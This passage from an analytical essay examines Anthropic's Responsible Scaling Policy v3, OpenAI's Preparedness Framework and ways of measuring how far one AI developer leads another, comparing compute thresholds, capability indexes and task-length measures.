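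Critics object to more than the missing number. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic promises a strong safety argument only when it is in the lead, and judges for itself whether the argument is strong. He wouldn't trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments either. He also notes that the policy doesn't list what he considers the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would then go ahead. The policy leaves room for a pause in cases it doesn't list, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider one, but it doesn't promise to pause.

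In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the change as a lower starting point. Anthropic used to plan for strong safeguards but allow itself to weaken them if competitors lacked them. Now it plans for weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund still prefer this to a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they worry that Anthropic assesses its own work.

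Karnofsky's objection is a good reason not to tie a pause automatically to a measured lead, but a much weaker reason not to publish an estimate of that lead. Anthropic could state its lead in months, with a range and the evidence for it, and leave the decision about pausing to judgement. The policy already requires a comparison with competitors' capabilities, but only when Anthropic considers the industry's risks high and justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers create anyway. Requiring the same comparison when Anthropic might be ahead would let outsiders dispute Anthropic's assessment.

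*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar clause that needs less information. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders can examine a released system, so nobody has to estimate how far ahead anyone is. Before adjusting, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But the clause only allows OpenAI to relax its requirements, and doesn't require it to slow down when it leads.

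### Other yardsticks

Laws, benchmark indexes and tests of task length already apply one scale to many developers, so they avoid the problem of separate baselines.

| Measure | Same starting point for every developer | Counts better software | Counts post-training | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' old triggers | No | Yes | Partly | Each company, about itself |
| Effective compute with a shared reference | Yes | Yes | If the rules include it | The companies and a checker |
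| Legal compute threshold | Yes | No | Its operations, but not their effect | The companies, though outsiders can sometimes estimate it |
| Capability index | Yes, if the models took the same tests | Yes | Yes | Anyone, for released models |
| Task length | Yes, with the same tasks | Yes | Yes | Evaluators with long, timed tasks |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models above $10^{26}$ FLOP. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets both laws, depends on these thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework doesn't.

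A developer can calculate its FLOP before a run starts, without anyone agreeing on a reference recipe. That makes raw compute practical for deciding which companies have legal duties, but it is a poor way to rank them. DeepSeek-V3 is below the European line and Llama 3.1 405B is above it, though the two were about equally capable. Developers at $2\times10^{25}$ and $9\times10^{26}$ FLOP are in the same European category despite a 45-fold difference. In the running example, A is above California's line and B is exactly on it, so a small correction to B's count would decide whether the law treats them alike.

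A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, reflects gains from software and post-training and gives a lag in months without a scaling curve. GPT-6 Astra's 2-point advantage over Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index equals about 1.7 months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Outsiders can make this comparison without any company's permission, but only for released models and mostly with published tests.

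Anthropic uses an index of this type to track its own rate of progress. Like a trigger, a rate doesn't measure the gap between developers. If A gains 14 points a year and B gains 10, A is improving faster, but either could be ahead. An index that a company fits only to its own models and private tests couldn't show the gap either, because it wouldn't include any competitor's model.

Task-length measures use skilled humans' working time as the reference. Unlike a training recipe, this reference doesn't become obsolete when a new architecture appears. The result is also easy to understand. If A's model can do 12-hour tasks and B's can do 4-hour tasks, the gap is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 doublings of task length.

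Converting this to months again depends on the pace of progress. AISI has estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at both 8 months and 4.7 months, which would put B's lag at nearly 13 months or about 7.5 respectively. The choice of success rate matters too, because a model that can finish very long tasks half the time may be less dependable on short ones than its competitor. The tests also take more expert time as models improve, since each human attempt at a week-long task takes a week. The most capable models, which are closest to Anthropic's definition of "highly capable", are therefore the hardest to measure.
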